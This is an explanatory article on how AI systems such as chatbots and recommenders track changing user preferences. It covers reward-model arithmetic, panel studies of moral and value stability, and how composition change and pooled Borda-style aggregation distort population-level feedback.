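# Tracking changing preferences in personalised and population-level AI systems

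## What preference drift is, and two ways an AI system can hold preferences

Preference drift is a lasting change over time in what a person or a population prefers. It is a problem for artificial intelligence because chatbots, recommender systems and similar products learn what people like from feedback, which developers usually collect in one period and rely on in the next. The mathematics of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, developed around tasks in which the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Human preferences, however, "constantly drift", as Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on how developers train language models with human judgments. If a person's preferences change after a model last learned from her, the model's errors grow over time. This concern motivated *Moral Change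 or Noise?* (2025), a study that questioned the same participants over several sessions.

### Preferences, values and feedback

A preference is a person's ranking of options, such as one answer over another or the train over the car. Researchers can't observe this ranking directly, so they have to infer it. Economists usually infer it from people's choices, which gives revealed preferences. Surveys ask people what they prefer, which gives stated preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe problems with both. People choose with limited time and knowledge, so they don't always pick what they would rank first. When they answer questions, they may misreport their tastes or react to the wording. People also judge the same object differently when they compare it with an alternative than when they rate it alone, so a product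 that replaced star ratings with side-by-side comparisons could record a shift in taste when only the question had changed.

Values lie a level deeper. A value is a lasting standard, such as honesty or thrift, by which a person judges options and gives reasons for preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences out of values, and they model a decision in three steps: a person evaluates the options by each standard that applies, weighs the results against one another where she can, and then chooses. Take a student who values both thoroughness and her own time. A long answer is thorough but slow to read, and which consideration wins may depend on whether her exam is next month or tomorrow morning. Her preference can flip while both values stay where they were. Nor does a match with someone's preferences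 guarantee a match with her values, since preferences may reflect superficial or fleeting desires, as Li observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026). (In reinforcement learning, "value" has an unrelated technical meaning, a numerical estimate of future reward, and Lambert warns that papers on human feedback do not always keep the two senses apart.)

Feedback is any evidence of preferences that a system receives, such as a thumbs-up, a rating from one to five, or a click. For language models, it is usually a comparison, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In some interfaces, the person also rates how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers often reduce this rating to a win or loss before training.

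### From choices to scores

A reward model turns such comparisons into scores. It is a learned function, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and it scores a response by how well the response fits the preferences in the data. Developers then use the scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several drafts. To get from wins and losses to scores, most of them rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person chooses A over B depends on the difference between the two scores, s(A) and s(B):

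P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. Inverting the formula shows that an observed choice rate of p corresponds to a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)).

In her first weeks with an assistant, a user compares a detailed answer with a short one 10 times and chooses the detailed one 8 times. Her score gap in favour of detail is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Some months later she makes 10 more comparisons and chooses the detailed answer only 4 times. The gap is now ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.41, which is a mild preference for short answers. A model that pools all 20 comparisons has 12 choices of detail to fit, or 60%, and arrives at a gap of about +0.41, which is a mild preference for detail. If both rates reflect her taste at the time, this estimate understates her earlier preference for detail and wrongly implies that she still has one.

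The cause lies in the fitting procedure, which looks for the gap d that makes the recorded choices most probable. In this case it maximises

12 · ln σ(d) + 8 · ln σ(−d)

where σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry formula. Dates appear nowhere in that expression. One could shuffle the 20 comparisons, or reverse them so that she grows fonder of detail, and the result would still be 0.41.

Comparisons can show only how scores differ, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. The fall from 1.39 to −0.41 is therefore equally consistent with a user who has come to like long answers less and with one who likes them as much as before but now likes short ones even more.

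### One model for everyone, or one for each user

All 20 comparisons came from one person, and the error arose from pooling them over time. Most reward models also pool comparisons from different people. A population-level system learns one set of preferences from many people's feedback. For example, a company collects comparisons from hired annotators or from its users, fits a single reward model to all of them, trains a chatbot against that model, and gives every user the same chatbot. This process discards the identity of the person who made each comparison, so the reward model represents the average rater. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for differences between raters, points out that this average rater does not match any individual annotator.

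The harm done by averaging preferences depends on how much people disagree. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's choice leaves 49% of its users unhappy every time. If it alternates in proportion to the votes, everyone is unhappy about half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two responses' scores is ln(0.51 / 0.49), or about 0.04, which is almost the same as it would be if nobody had a preference.

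Barreto and colleagues then compare a system that chooses a response without information about the user with one that has that information. Write z for a given user's chance of preferring the first response, and E for the average over users. Without that information, the highest average chance of giving the preferred response is max(E z, 1 − E z). With it, the highest is E max(z, 1 − z), which is never smaller. In the running example, half of all users choose detail 80% of the time and the other half 40%. Giving everyone the detailed answer satisfies people 60% of the time. Giving detailed answers to the first half and short ones to the second raises this to 70%, the average of 80% and 60%. The same arithmetic applies when the two groups are instead two periods for a single user. Her early period is over, though, so detailed answers now suit her 40% of the time and short ones would suit her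 60%.

A personalised system keeps a separate model, profile or memory of each user's preferences. In the design of Barreto and colleagues, developers first use feedback from many people to learn a set of general features of responses. A response's score for a particular user is a weighted sum of those features. For a new user, the features stay frozen and the system learns only her weights, which can take just a few comparisons. Drift would then appear as a change in her weights, if the frozen features cover whatever she has come to care about. Other personalised systems hold preferences as text. In one experiment in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a language model summarised each user's past interactions into a short description of her tastes and interests, which a reward model then received together with the question.

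A population-level model can draw on the judgments of all annotators, whereas a personalised one must learn each user's preferences from her own limited feedback, as *PerSPL* (2026) emphasises. When people agree with one another, the extra flexibility brings no benefit, and Barreto and colleagues show that the system may then need more examples to reach the same accuracy. Drift reduces the useful data further. Separating one user from the crowd leaves 20 comparisons, of which only ten reflect her current preferences. A personalised system that keeps the older ten to have enough data repeats the error of the pooled fit, so personalisation alone does not keep a user's profile up to date.

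Current products combine both designs. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has a shared model, and for an update of that model in April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also tried candidate versions on small numbers of users and looked at aggregate ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. ChatGPT also has a separate memory for each user, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024 and described in June 2026 as how ChatGPT learns a person's preferences, projects and constraints. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, this memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, standing instructions from the user, files and connected apps such as Gmail. In an example from OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, a user who once mentioned that she likes Thai food may find it reflected in a later suggestion for lunch.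 If she has the setting "Improve the model for everyone" switched on, OpenAI may also use her chats and saved memories to improve its models, so a change in her taste can affect her own profile directly and the shared model in combination with other users' data.

### Six sources of an apparent shift

When a user's choices change, a personalised system can revise its profile of her, leave the profile as it was, or record the new evidence separately as belonging to a different situation. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes maintaining a user profile as a decision among these options. (The paper uses "persona drift" for a model failure, in which the model gradually departs from what the user wants as a conversation grows, whereas preference drift is a change in the user.) The right option depends on why the choices changed, and the change from 8 in 10 to 4 in 10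 has at least six possible sources.

The change in the user's choices may be noise, meaning variation that comes from attention, mood or a hard choice rather than a changed preference. Perhaps she made her recent comparisons on a crowded train and tapped whichever answer was on top. Careless answering pulls the rate of choice towards 50% and the score gap towards zero, so a shrinking gap can mean a weaker preference or less careful answers. Small samples also vary by chance. Someone who picks at random will choose the detailed answer four times or fewer in more than a third of runs of ten. If the change is noise, the system should not update the profile.

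A change of context can produce the same figures without any randomness. Suppose she always wants detail for her coursework and never for recipes. If 8 of her 10 early questions are about coursework, but only 4 of her 10 recent ones are, she goes from choosing detail 8 times in 10 to 4 times in 10, even though her preference within each subject has not changed. *EXACT* (2026), which proposes a method for personalising a model's answers as it writes them, reports that individual users show different preferences across prompts and topics. The remedy here is to keep a separate entry for each subject.

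New information changes a preference by changing a belief. For example, a user who prefers an assistant's long answers switches to short ones when she finds out that the long ones contain more mistakes. She cared about accuracy all along. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat such cases as comparatively easy, because a system can aim at what the person would want if she knew more, though philosophers dispute what counts as an informed preference.

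A genuine change of values is harder to handle. Suppose a user comes to care about working things out for herself, so that a full answer now spoils the exercise. She has not discovered an error in her earlier view, and her new preference need not be better informed or more rational than the old one. A system that revises her profile follows her new values, and whether it should always do so is as much a moral question as a technical one.

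The system itself may have helped cause the shift. For example, the assistant starts giving short answers by default, she gets used to them, and after a few months she picks them when offered a choice. Franklin and colleagues stress that preference and behaviour influence each other, since people act on what they like and also come to like what they have been doing. Induced change is the part of a change that would not have happened without the AI system. It can overlap with the cases above, since an assistant may also alter a preference by teaching its user a fact. Revising the profile to match an induced change is awkward because the system would be treating its own effect as evidence of what she wanted.

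The feedback may also come from different people. Her brother starts to use her account, and he likes short answers. Or a company releases a phone app, and new users who read on small screens supply a growing share of the ratings for its shared model. The average preference for detail falls even though each person ranks the answers exactly as before. This is a composition change. Separate profiles for the two siblings would show no change in either of them, but the developers of the shared model have to decide whether the chatbot should adapt to the new average.

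## How much one person's preferences move, and how much of it is noise

Researchers have to question the same people more than once to tell a changed preference from noise, but in most surveys that supply moral preferences to AI systems, each person answers only once. In a few studies, researchers questioned participants again after intervals ranging from minutes to 12 years.

### Repeated choices over two weeks

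In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions were repeated in every session. The analysis covers two small groups, of 19 and 52 people. Participants departed from their own usual answer about 1% of the time or less on questions where nearly everyone agreed, and 10–14% of the time on questions that divided the group.

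*Moral Change or Noise?* used a similar design with a larger sample. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart, and all five took a little over eight days. Each session again had 60 comparisons, now with eight facts about each patient, such as life years gained, child dependents, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the position of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. In the two simplest of these, seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, while in the two hardest, four facts favoured each patient.

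The researchers measured response stability for each person and each repeated scenario:

response stability = times she chose her more frequent answer / times she saw the scenario

A score of 1 means that she always chose the same patient, and 0.5 means an even split. (The paper once describes the score as the share of answers that deviate, which is the opposite, but its formula is the one above.) On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when a scenario involved more trade-offs.

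Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would average about 0.62 over ten showings, or 38% instability, rather than 0.5, because her "usual" answer is whichever came up more often. The observed rates are well below that, and fixed preferences can produce them under the Bradley-Terry model. The assistant user who chose detailed answers 8 times in 10 had a score gap of 1.39, and if that gap never changed, she would still pick the short answer 20% of the time.

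Answers were least stable in close calls, as this model predicts. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact, used those weights to score both patients, and found that answers were less stable when the scores were closer. Answers were also less stable among people who spread their weight over more facts and among those who took longer to decide. The researchers conclude that instability is more than random noise, since it varies with how people deliberate. But if noise includes wavering over hard choices, these results explain the noise and give little evidence that preferences changed. They do make it unlikely that carelessness is the main cause. Boerstler and colleagues likewise found that unusual answers to divisive questions took longer than usual ones (a mean of 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 in one scenario), whereas hasty tapping would have made them quicker.

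Response stability also doesn't depend on the order of the answers. A participant who seems to have changed her mind, picking patient A at both showings in the first three sessions and patient B at both showings in the last two, would score 0.6. So would a participant who seems never to have decided, picking each patient once in each of the first four sessions and A twice in the fifth.

### Changes in the rule behind the answers

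A second measure uses all 60 answers from a session. For each participant and session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicts which patient she would choose. They then gave the models from two sessions the same 10,000 random comparisons and counted how often the predictions matched. Model stability corrects this rate for matches that would arise by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

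If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

Sixty answers are not many, so even a perfectly consistent person would yield somewhat different models from one session to the next. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues wrote a fixed rule (prefer the patient with more dependents, break ties by lower alcohol use, and so on), used it to answer the questions participants had seen, and fitted a model to each session. Two models of this rule agreed on only about 88% of comparisons. Two models of the same real person agreed on about 80%, and models of two different people on 73–75%. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 88% and 80% as evidence that people change how they decide. The gap could also arise without any such change, because real people with fixed priorities still answer somewhat inconsistently, which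 the rule never does.

The interval between sessions helps to tell these explanations apart. If a person's answers waver independently from one session to the next, agreement falls by the same amount whether the sessions are two days apart or eight, whereas drift lowers it further as the gap grows. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports a weak decline with time, with a rank correlation of −0.12 between model stability and the time between sessions (the text calls it positive, but the coefficient is negative). The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the time gap accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in ranks. Growing tired of the task, or getting used to it, would also make the correlation more negative.

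The researchers then split participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Group | People | Repeated answers | Session models | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 147 | stable | stable | relied more and more on the fact they weighted most |
| C2 | 49 | stable | unstable | same trend, from a more even spread of weights |
| C3 | 55 | unstable | stable | used many facts throughout, with little change |
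| C4 | 153 | unstable | unstable | used many facts and kept reweighting them |

A median split labels about half of the sample unstable however steady people are, so the group sizes do not show how common drift is. The evidence for reweighting in C4 also needs care, because the researchers added up the squared changes in each person's weights from session to session, and that total cannot fall. A strong upward trend (a correlation of 0.74 with session number) would therefore appear even if the weights were only fluctuating around fixed values.

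Instability makes people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest, the error rate was 0.16 higher for group C4 than for group C1. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on answers pooled from everyone. This population-level model's error rate differed by only 0.05 between the two groups, but it was higher than that of the personal models in every group.

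Higher error is not in itself a sign of drift. If a person gives her usual answer to a hard question 80% of the time, no model can predict more than 80% of those answers, even with fresh data. Error that grows after training is better evidence, and the researchers looked for it by training on one session and testing on later ones. For C4, error rose significantly in three of the four cases, but the rise was small. The regression coefficients in the extended version of the paper imply that a model trained on the first session gained about four percentage points of error over the next four sessions. C3 had a similar rise, even though its session models were supposedly stable. In the same regression, C4's error was about ten points higher than C1's right after training. Over a week or so, then, wavering added more to prediction error than drift did.

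### Ratings before and after a planned event

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to find out how often events such as changing jobs or moving house shift everyday preferences. They needed the figure to build realistic simulated users for a test of AI assistants. In seven surveys, about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 preferences, from spicy food to competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. Each time, they also described a new experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether it had happened and rated the six again. The released dataset has 83,024 ratings.

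The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events that had happened or were under way, 17.5% met this standard (95% confidence interval 13.2–21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average. This share of events depends heavily on the threshold, and would be 69.6% with a one-point minimum and 6.6% with a four-point minimum.

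Neither the main analysis nor its appendix has a baseline for retest noise, the movement expected if people rated the same things twice with no event in between. The 17.5% is therefore how often clusters of ratings moved during periods that contained an event, whether or not the event caused the movement.

If events had no effect and each rating had the same independent chance of moving three points or more, a rough calculation suggests that a chance of about 13% per rating would be enough for 17.5% of events to qualify. That would take a random error with a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 points each time a person rates something, which is not implausible on a seven-point scale. However, independent noise would move only about 2.2 ratings in a typical qualifying event, fewer than the observed average of 2.61. Some events may really have shifted several preferences together, but a few careless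 participants would produce the same clustering.

The dataset allows a better comparison because it includes some planned events that were delayed or cancelled, which Li and colleagues leave out of the estimate. If the linked ratings changed just as often when the planned event had not happened, events would explain little. Participants also rated event-linked preferences again in later surveys, which could show whether a change lasted. Until someone makes these comparisons, the 17.5% cannot be treated as a rate of preference drift.

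The figure may also not generalise to other people, since nearly all participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Participants chose the six preferences they expected the event to affect, so an average preference would probably move less.

### Values over years

Psychologists have also tracked basic values, such as security, achievement and care for others. Most of their long-term studies of adults cover only three months to three years, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020.

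The study measured rank-order stability, which is high if the people who care most about a value at one time still care most about it later. Averaged over nine values, the correlation was 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, and 0.44 between 2008 and 2020.

Most of the gap between the one-year correlation of 0.53 and a perfect correlation of 1 must come from imprecise measurement or passing states that affect every survey. If real change caused the gap and continued at the same rate, the correlation after 12 years would be practically zero, but between 2008 and 2020 it was 0.44. Over the three years from 2014 to 2017, it was also about 0.53. If noise accounted for all of the gap in the first year, the correlation between people's underlying values in 2008 and 2020 would be about 0.44 / 0.53, or 0.83.

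A study that compares only two nearby dates can't make this correction. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* cites an Australian study in which people's scores taken two years apart correlated at 0.58 for self-direction and 0.26 for power. Without further surveys, it is hard to say whether people's views on power had changed or the questions had measured them badly.

Rank-order stability does not capture changes that everyone shares, because the ranking stays the same if all participants come to value security more. Leijen and colleagues therefore also tracked averages. Millennials, the youngest generation in the panel, came to care less about stimulation and power and more about security and self-direction. Older generations changed less, and the oldest hardly at all. Rank order was also least stable among Millennials, with a 12-year correlation of 0.34, against 0.47 for baby boomers.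 So a fixed schedule for refreshing user profiles would suit some age groups better than others.

### Can people predict their own change?

If a system asks users how long their stated preferences will hold, psychologists have reason to doubt the answers. In 2013, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson named the "end of history illusion", in which people believe that they have changed a lot in the past but will change little in the future. They mainly compared how much people of one age expected to change over the next decade with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the last one. This comparison leaves open the possibility that people remember more change than occurred, in which case their predictions may be accurate.

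Economists describe a related pattern, projection bias, in which people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. Li and colleagues' data allow a more direct test, because participants forecast their own ratings at each survey and later gave the actual ones. If participants show projection bias, their forecasts should change less over time than their actual ratings.

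Noise can produce this result too. Suppose a woman's liking for spicy food stays at 5 out of 7, but her ratings vary between 4 and 6. She correctly forecasts a 5 every time, yet her ratings still change more than she predicted. A fair test has to measure whether people fail to predict the direction of lasting shifts, excluding this random variation.

### Why days, weeks and decades give different pictures

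Much of the difference between these studies follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that each answer equals a person's true preference plus noise with variance n, and that the true preference takes small random steps that add variance d per month. The difference between two answers given t months apart then has variance

2n + d · t

The noise term is present at any interval, while the drift term starts near zero and grows. With n = 1 and d = 0.1, drift accounts for about 5% of the variance after one month and half of it after 20 months. A week-long study will therefore find mostly noise, even among people whose preferences are changing, and needs many repeated answers to detect drift.

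The Dutch correlations show that real preferences change only within limits. Some noise also persists across answers. A bad mood, for example, may last an afternoon and affect a whole session, so two answers given a few minutes apart can agree and still misrepresent the person. Long studies can miss real changes that later reverse. Someone who became more averse to risk after an accident in 2012 and returned to her earlier attitude by 2018 would look stable in a comparison of 2008 with 2020.

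The studies also measure different things. A person's choice between two patients can flip when their priorities barely change, because the two patients may score almost equally on those priorities. Their rating of how much they like crowds can depend on their latest night out, while their commitment to security can outlast many changes in that rating. The 6–20%, the 17.5% and the 0.44 are therefore not estimates of the same rate of change, and a developer can't use any of them to work out how quickly a profile of writing preferences goes out of date.

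### Why choices rarely reveal the cause

Even a clear trend in someone's choices doesn't show what caused it. Participants in C1 and C2 came to rely more on one fact about the patients. *Moral Change or Noise?* offers two explanations, both of which predict the same choices. Participants may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case an AI system should probably learn from their earlier, fuller deliberation. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices, in which case the later answers represent them better.

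The unstable groups are also hard to interpret. Their preferences may not have formed yet, or they may have thought that every case deserved to be weighed afresh. Boerstler and colleagues add that some people may have been indifferent. A person who finds two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each day without changing her view. More choices of the same kind would not settle these questions, so both papers suggest also asking people for their reasons.

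People's stated reasons can also be unreliable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants who finished all five sessions rated how strongly each fact had influenced them. The mismatch between these ratings and the weights inferred from their choices was largest in C1 and C2, the groups with the steadiest answers. People in these groups probably named more facts as important than they had used. The difference between groups was borderline significant, but it suggests that people who choose consistently do not necessarily describe their own rule well.

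## What drift means for one person and for a population average

Enough repeated answers from one person can show that her preference has changed. An average over many people is weaker evidence, because it can change even if nobody's preference has, and if everybody's preference changes, the changes can cancel out and leave the average the same.

### How a change in an average splits in two

Suppose an assistant has two groups of users. Among those who read on a laptop, 80% approve of long answers, and among those who read on a phone, 20% do. The average approval M depends on each group's share of the users, s, and its approval rate, m:

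M = Σ s · m

The sum runs over the groups. Between an earlier date 0 and a later date 1, both numbers can change, and the change in their product splits exactly into two parts:

s₁m₁ − s₀m₀ = ½(s₀ + s₁)(m₁ − m₀) + ½(m₀ + m₁)(s₁ − s₀)

Adding this up over the groups gives

change in M = Σ (average share × change in rate) + Σ (average rate × change in share)

The first sum is the change within groups, and the second is the composition change.

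| Case | Laptop share | Laptop approval | Phone approval | Average | Within groups | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | – | – |
| More laptop users | 60% | 80% | 20% | 56% | 0 | +6 |
| Groups swap views | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| More laptop users, who like long answers less | 60% | 70% | 20% | 50% | −5.5 | +5.5 |

When laptop users grow from half to 60% of the total, the average rises by six points although both groups think exactly what they thought before. When the groups swap views, each moves by 60 points, and the two movements cancel. In the last row, a real decline among laptop users disappears from the average because there are now more of them. (Taking the average of the two dates is a convention. With the earlier shares and the later rates, the last row would read −5 and +5.)

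How well the split separates changes in preference from changes in composition depends on the groups chosen. A fall from 80% to 70% among laptop users may itself be a composition change, if the newest laptop users like long answers less. Finer groups, by age or month of joining, still have the same problem within each group. Treating each person as a separate group removes the problem but limits the calculation to people who gave feedback at both dates. These people are a selected sample, because users annoyed by long answers are more likely to have left.

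### Turnover in feedback data

In feedback data, each group is weighted by its share of comparisons, so people who rate more often count for more. Suppose there are as many laptop users as phone users, and approval is 80% among laptop users and 20% among phone users. If both groups rate equally often, average approval is 50%. If a redesigned rating button leads laptop users to rate twice as often as phone users, they supply two thirds of the data, and average approval rises to 60% without anyone joining or leaving.

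The mix of prompts changes too. The formula applies equally when the groups are types of question, so a shared model's data can shift towards favouring detailed responses at the start of a university term because more of the questions are about coursework. The available responses also change whenever developers update the chatbot.

How a developer should respond to a composition change depends on whether the annotators or the users have changed. If the company has hired a new team of annotators, the users are the same people as before, so there is no reason to change the chatbot. If the users are different, the best single answer for the current audience may well be different too, and it would be reasonable to change the default. It would still be a mistake to conclude that people have come to like long answers and apply that conclusion to long-standing users.

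### Changing minds or changing generations

Sociologists have studied the same problem in public opinion. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, dropped the question. People may have changed their minds, or older people may have died and been replaced by younger people with different views. The second process, called cohort replacement, is a composition change.

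Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, set two models of the individual against each other. Under "settled dispositions", each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a temporary influence that leaves no trace. Under "active updating", each answer starts from the previous one, so whatever moved a person last time carries forward:

settled dispositions: answer now = baseline + temporary influence

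active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influence

Three answers from the same person are enough to tell the models apart. Someone might answer no and then yes. If she has a fixed baseline, the order of her answers carries no information, so her third answer is equally likely to match either. If she has updated, her third answer should match the second.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 of the survey's questions, which the same people answered three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. With fixed baselines, about 129 of them should have kept the new answer at the third, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the excess of 18, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting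 change. The true number is probably about twice that, because the expected 129 already includes half of any lasting changers. An excess of 18 therefore points to about 37 lasting changers, or 1.6% of the sample. By the original count, lasting change affected under 1% of the sample on most questions and never more than 5%, so even if these figures are doubled, most people showed no lasting change on any given question.

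For 75 of the 183 questions, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating. All six questions on gay rights did show updating, during years when the issue was almost always in the news. So did habits that other people or physical objects help to maintain, such as going to church or owning a gun. The evidence of updating was strongest for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, and it was concentrated in the panel in which the president changed between the first two interviews. The question's wording stayed the same, but it then referred to a different administration. Ratings of "the assistant" have the same weakness, because an update can replace the model behind the name.

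The test also does not count a shift as updating if every respondent moves the same distance in the same direction, because the statistical model absorbs the shift into a constant. Such a shift still changes the population average. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, dealt with this by modelling shifts in the average between interviews separately. They analysed each panel on its own, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel. A settled-dispositions model fitted best in 71% of them and an active-updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. A stricter model, with no updating and no movement in the average, still fitted 83% acceptably.

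Four years may be too short to see much change. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries, and let each person's answers follow their own straight line over time. On this model, people change persistently, but the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers fluctuate considerably from year to year. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, the straight-line model did best on 297 of the 428 measures and the settled-dispositions model on 112. The average change was about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

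Edelmann and colleagues argue that the two camps disagree less than it seems. Comparing models tests whether anyone changes, and with enough people and years, someone nearly always does. Edelmann and colleagues instead measure how much of the lasting variation in answers comes from people changing during the study and how much from differences that were there at the start. Across 609 questions in seven surveys, they found that change was common and generally small. Their question is more useful, but answering it doesn't settle where a trend comes from. Opinions can differ so widely between people that a modest change within each person looks negligible by comparison, yet still accounts for most of the change in the average.

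Even a panel in which people did change leaves open what kind of change it was. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, write the average change as a product:

average change = rate × strength × direction

The rate of change is the proportion of people who changed, its strength is how far they moved on average, and its direction is the balance of upward over downward movers. An average rise of 0.2 points on a scale could mean that everyone moved up by 0.2, that a tenth of people moved up by 2, or that 40% moved up by one point while 20% moved down by one. American support for legalising marijuana rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later, and some of the rise occurred within panels of people whom the survey interviewed repeatedly. Keskintürk and colleagues simulated many combinations of rate, strength and direction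 and kept those that resembled the real answers. These included both a small shift in a large part of the public and a complete switch by a small group. They could identify which individuals had changed only under very narrow conditions. The panels also changed in composition, because some people dropped out and those who stayed were slightly more favourable to legalisation.

The pattern appears in fiction as well as in surveys. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) examined 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999 and found that 54.7% of the variation associated with time was better explained by the author's year of birth than by the book's year of publication.

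If adults' preferences about chatbots behave like their opinions, a large shift in average feedback over a few months is unlikely to come mainly from lasting changes of mind. An app's users can also turn over far faster than generations do. The comparison with opinions is limited, though, because most people formed their tastes in chatbots recently. On several questions, Kiley and Vaisey found that updating was concentrated among respondents aged 30 or under, who were still settling into their views, and new chatbot users of any age may resemble them.

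### What a pooled reward model learns when people disagree

So far the average has been a simple approval rate. A reward model fitted to comparisons from many people combines their preferences in a less obvious way, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's judgment but that the model never receives as input, such as the rater's identity, or the date if preferences vary with the day or month.

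Their main theorem concerns the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score, the learned scores rank the options by their Borda count. This is a voting rule in which an option's score is its average chance of winning against the others:

Borda score of A = average over the other options B of P(A chosen over B)

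With only two options, the rule amounts to a majority vote and ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% are high-income and each lose 1 unit of benefit from the information, while the other 20% each gain 10. Including it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per applicant on average. But the comparisons favour leaving it out by four to one, so the reward model learns to omit it. It would learn to include the information only if low-income students supplied more than half of the data, although including it is worthwhile on average even when they make up only a tenth.

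With a third option, the Borda count can rank one answer length first even though a majority prefers another. Suppose laptop users prefer long answers to medium and medium to short, while phone users prefer medium to short and short to long. Laptop users supply 60% of the comparisons. Long answers beat each alternative 60% of the time, so their Borda score, or average win rate, is 0.6. Medium answers beat long ones 40% of the time and short ones every time, so their score is 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks medium first, although a majority prefers long. When laptop users supply 70% of the comparisons, long scores 0.7 and medium 0.65, so the ranking flips even though no rater's preferences have changed and most raters preferred long to medium at both dates.

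The ranking can also flip when the set of answers being compared changes. If short answers are removed from the comparisons in the 60/40 mix, perhaps because a new version of the chatbot rarely writes them, medium answers lose their easy wins and long ones come out ahead, 60 to 40. Misreporting can have the same effect. If the laptop users falsely report that they like medium answers least, the score for medium falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and their favourite wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have an incentive to misreport in this way, so feedback can shift without any change in what people want.

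Hidden context is harmless if its effect on the score is random and follows the same pattern for every option, as with ordinary inattention. The learned ranking then agrees with the ranking by average benefit. The two rankings can differ when hidden context affects some options more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone in every case, so a better fitting procedure cannot always solve the problem.

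They propose a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. So the model could detect that its data mixed different standards, even without labels showing which standard each rater had used. It would still miss the swap in the table above, because when two equal groups exchange views, the range of scores stays as wide as before. Only a record of who gave which answer would reveal the change.

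### What a separate profile adds, and what it exposes

A personalised system has all or most of a record of each user's preferences over time. If each user has her own profile, new users cannot alter anyone else's, and the share of laptop users no longer matters. To that extent, personalisation removes composition change, and a shift in a profile is better evidence of drift than a shift in the pooled average.

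One person's profile is also an average, and the same formula applies, with the situations in which the person gives feedback as the groups. A user who wants detail for coursework but not for recipes will seem to change preferences when term ends. If two people share an account, its profile averages their preferences and shifts whenever one of them starts to use the account more.

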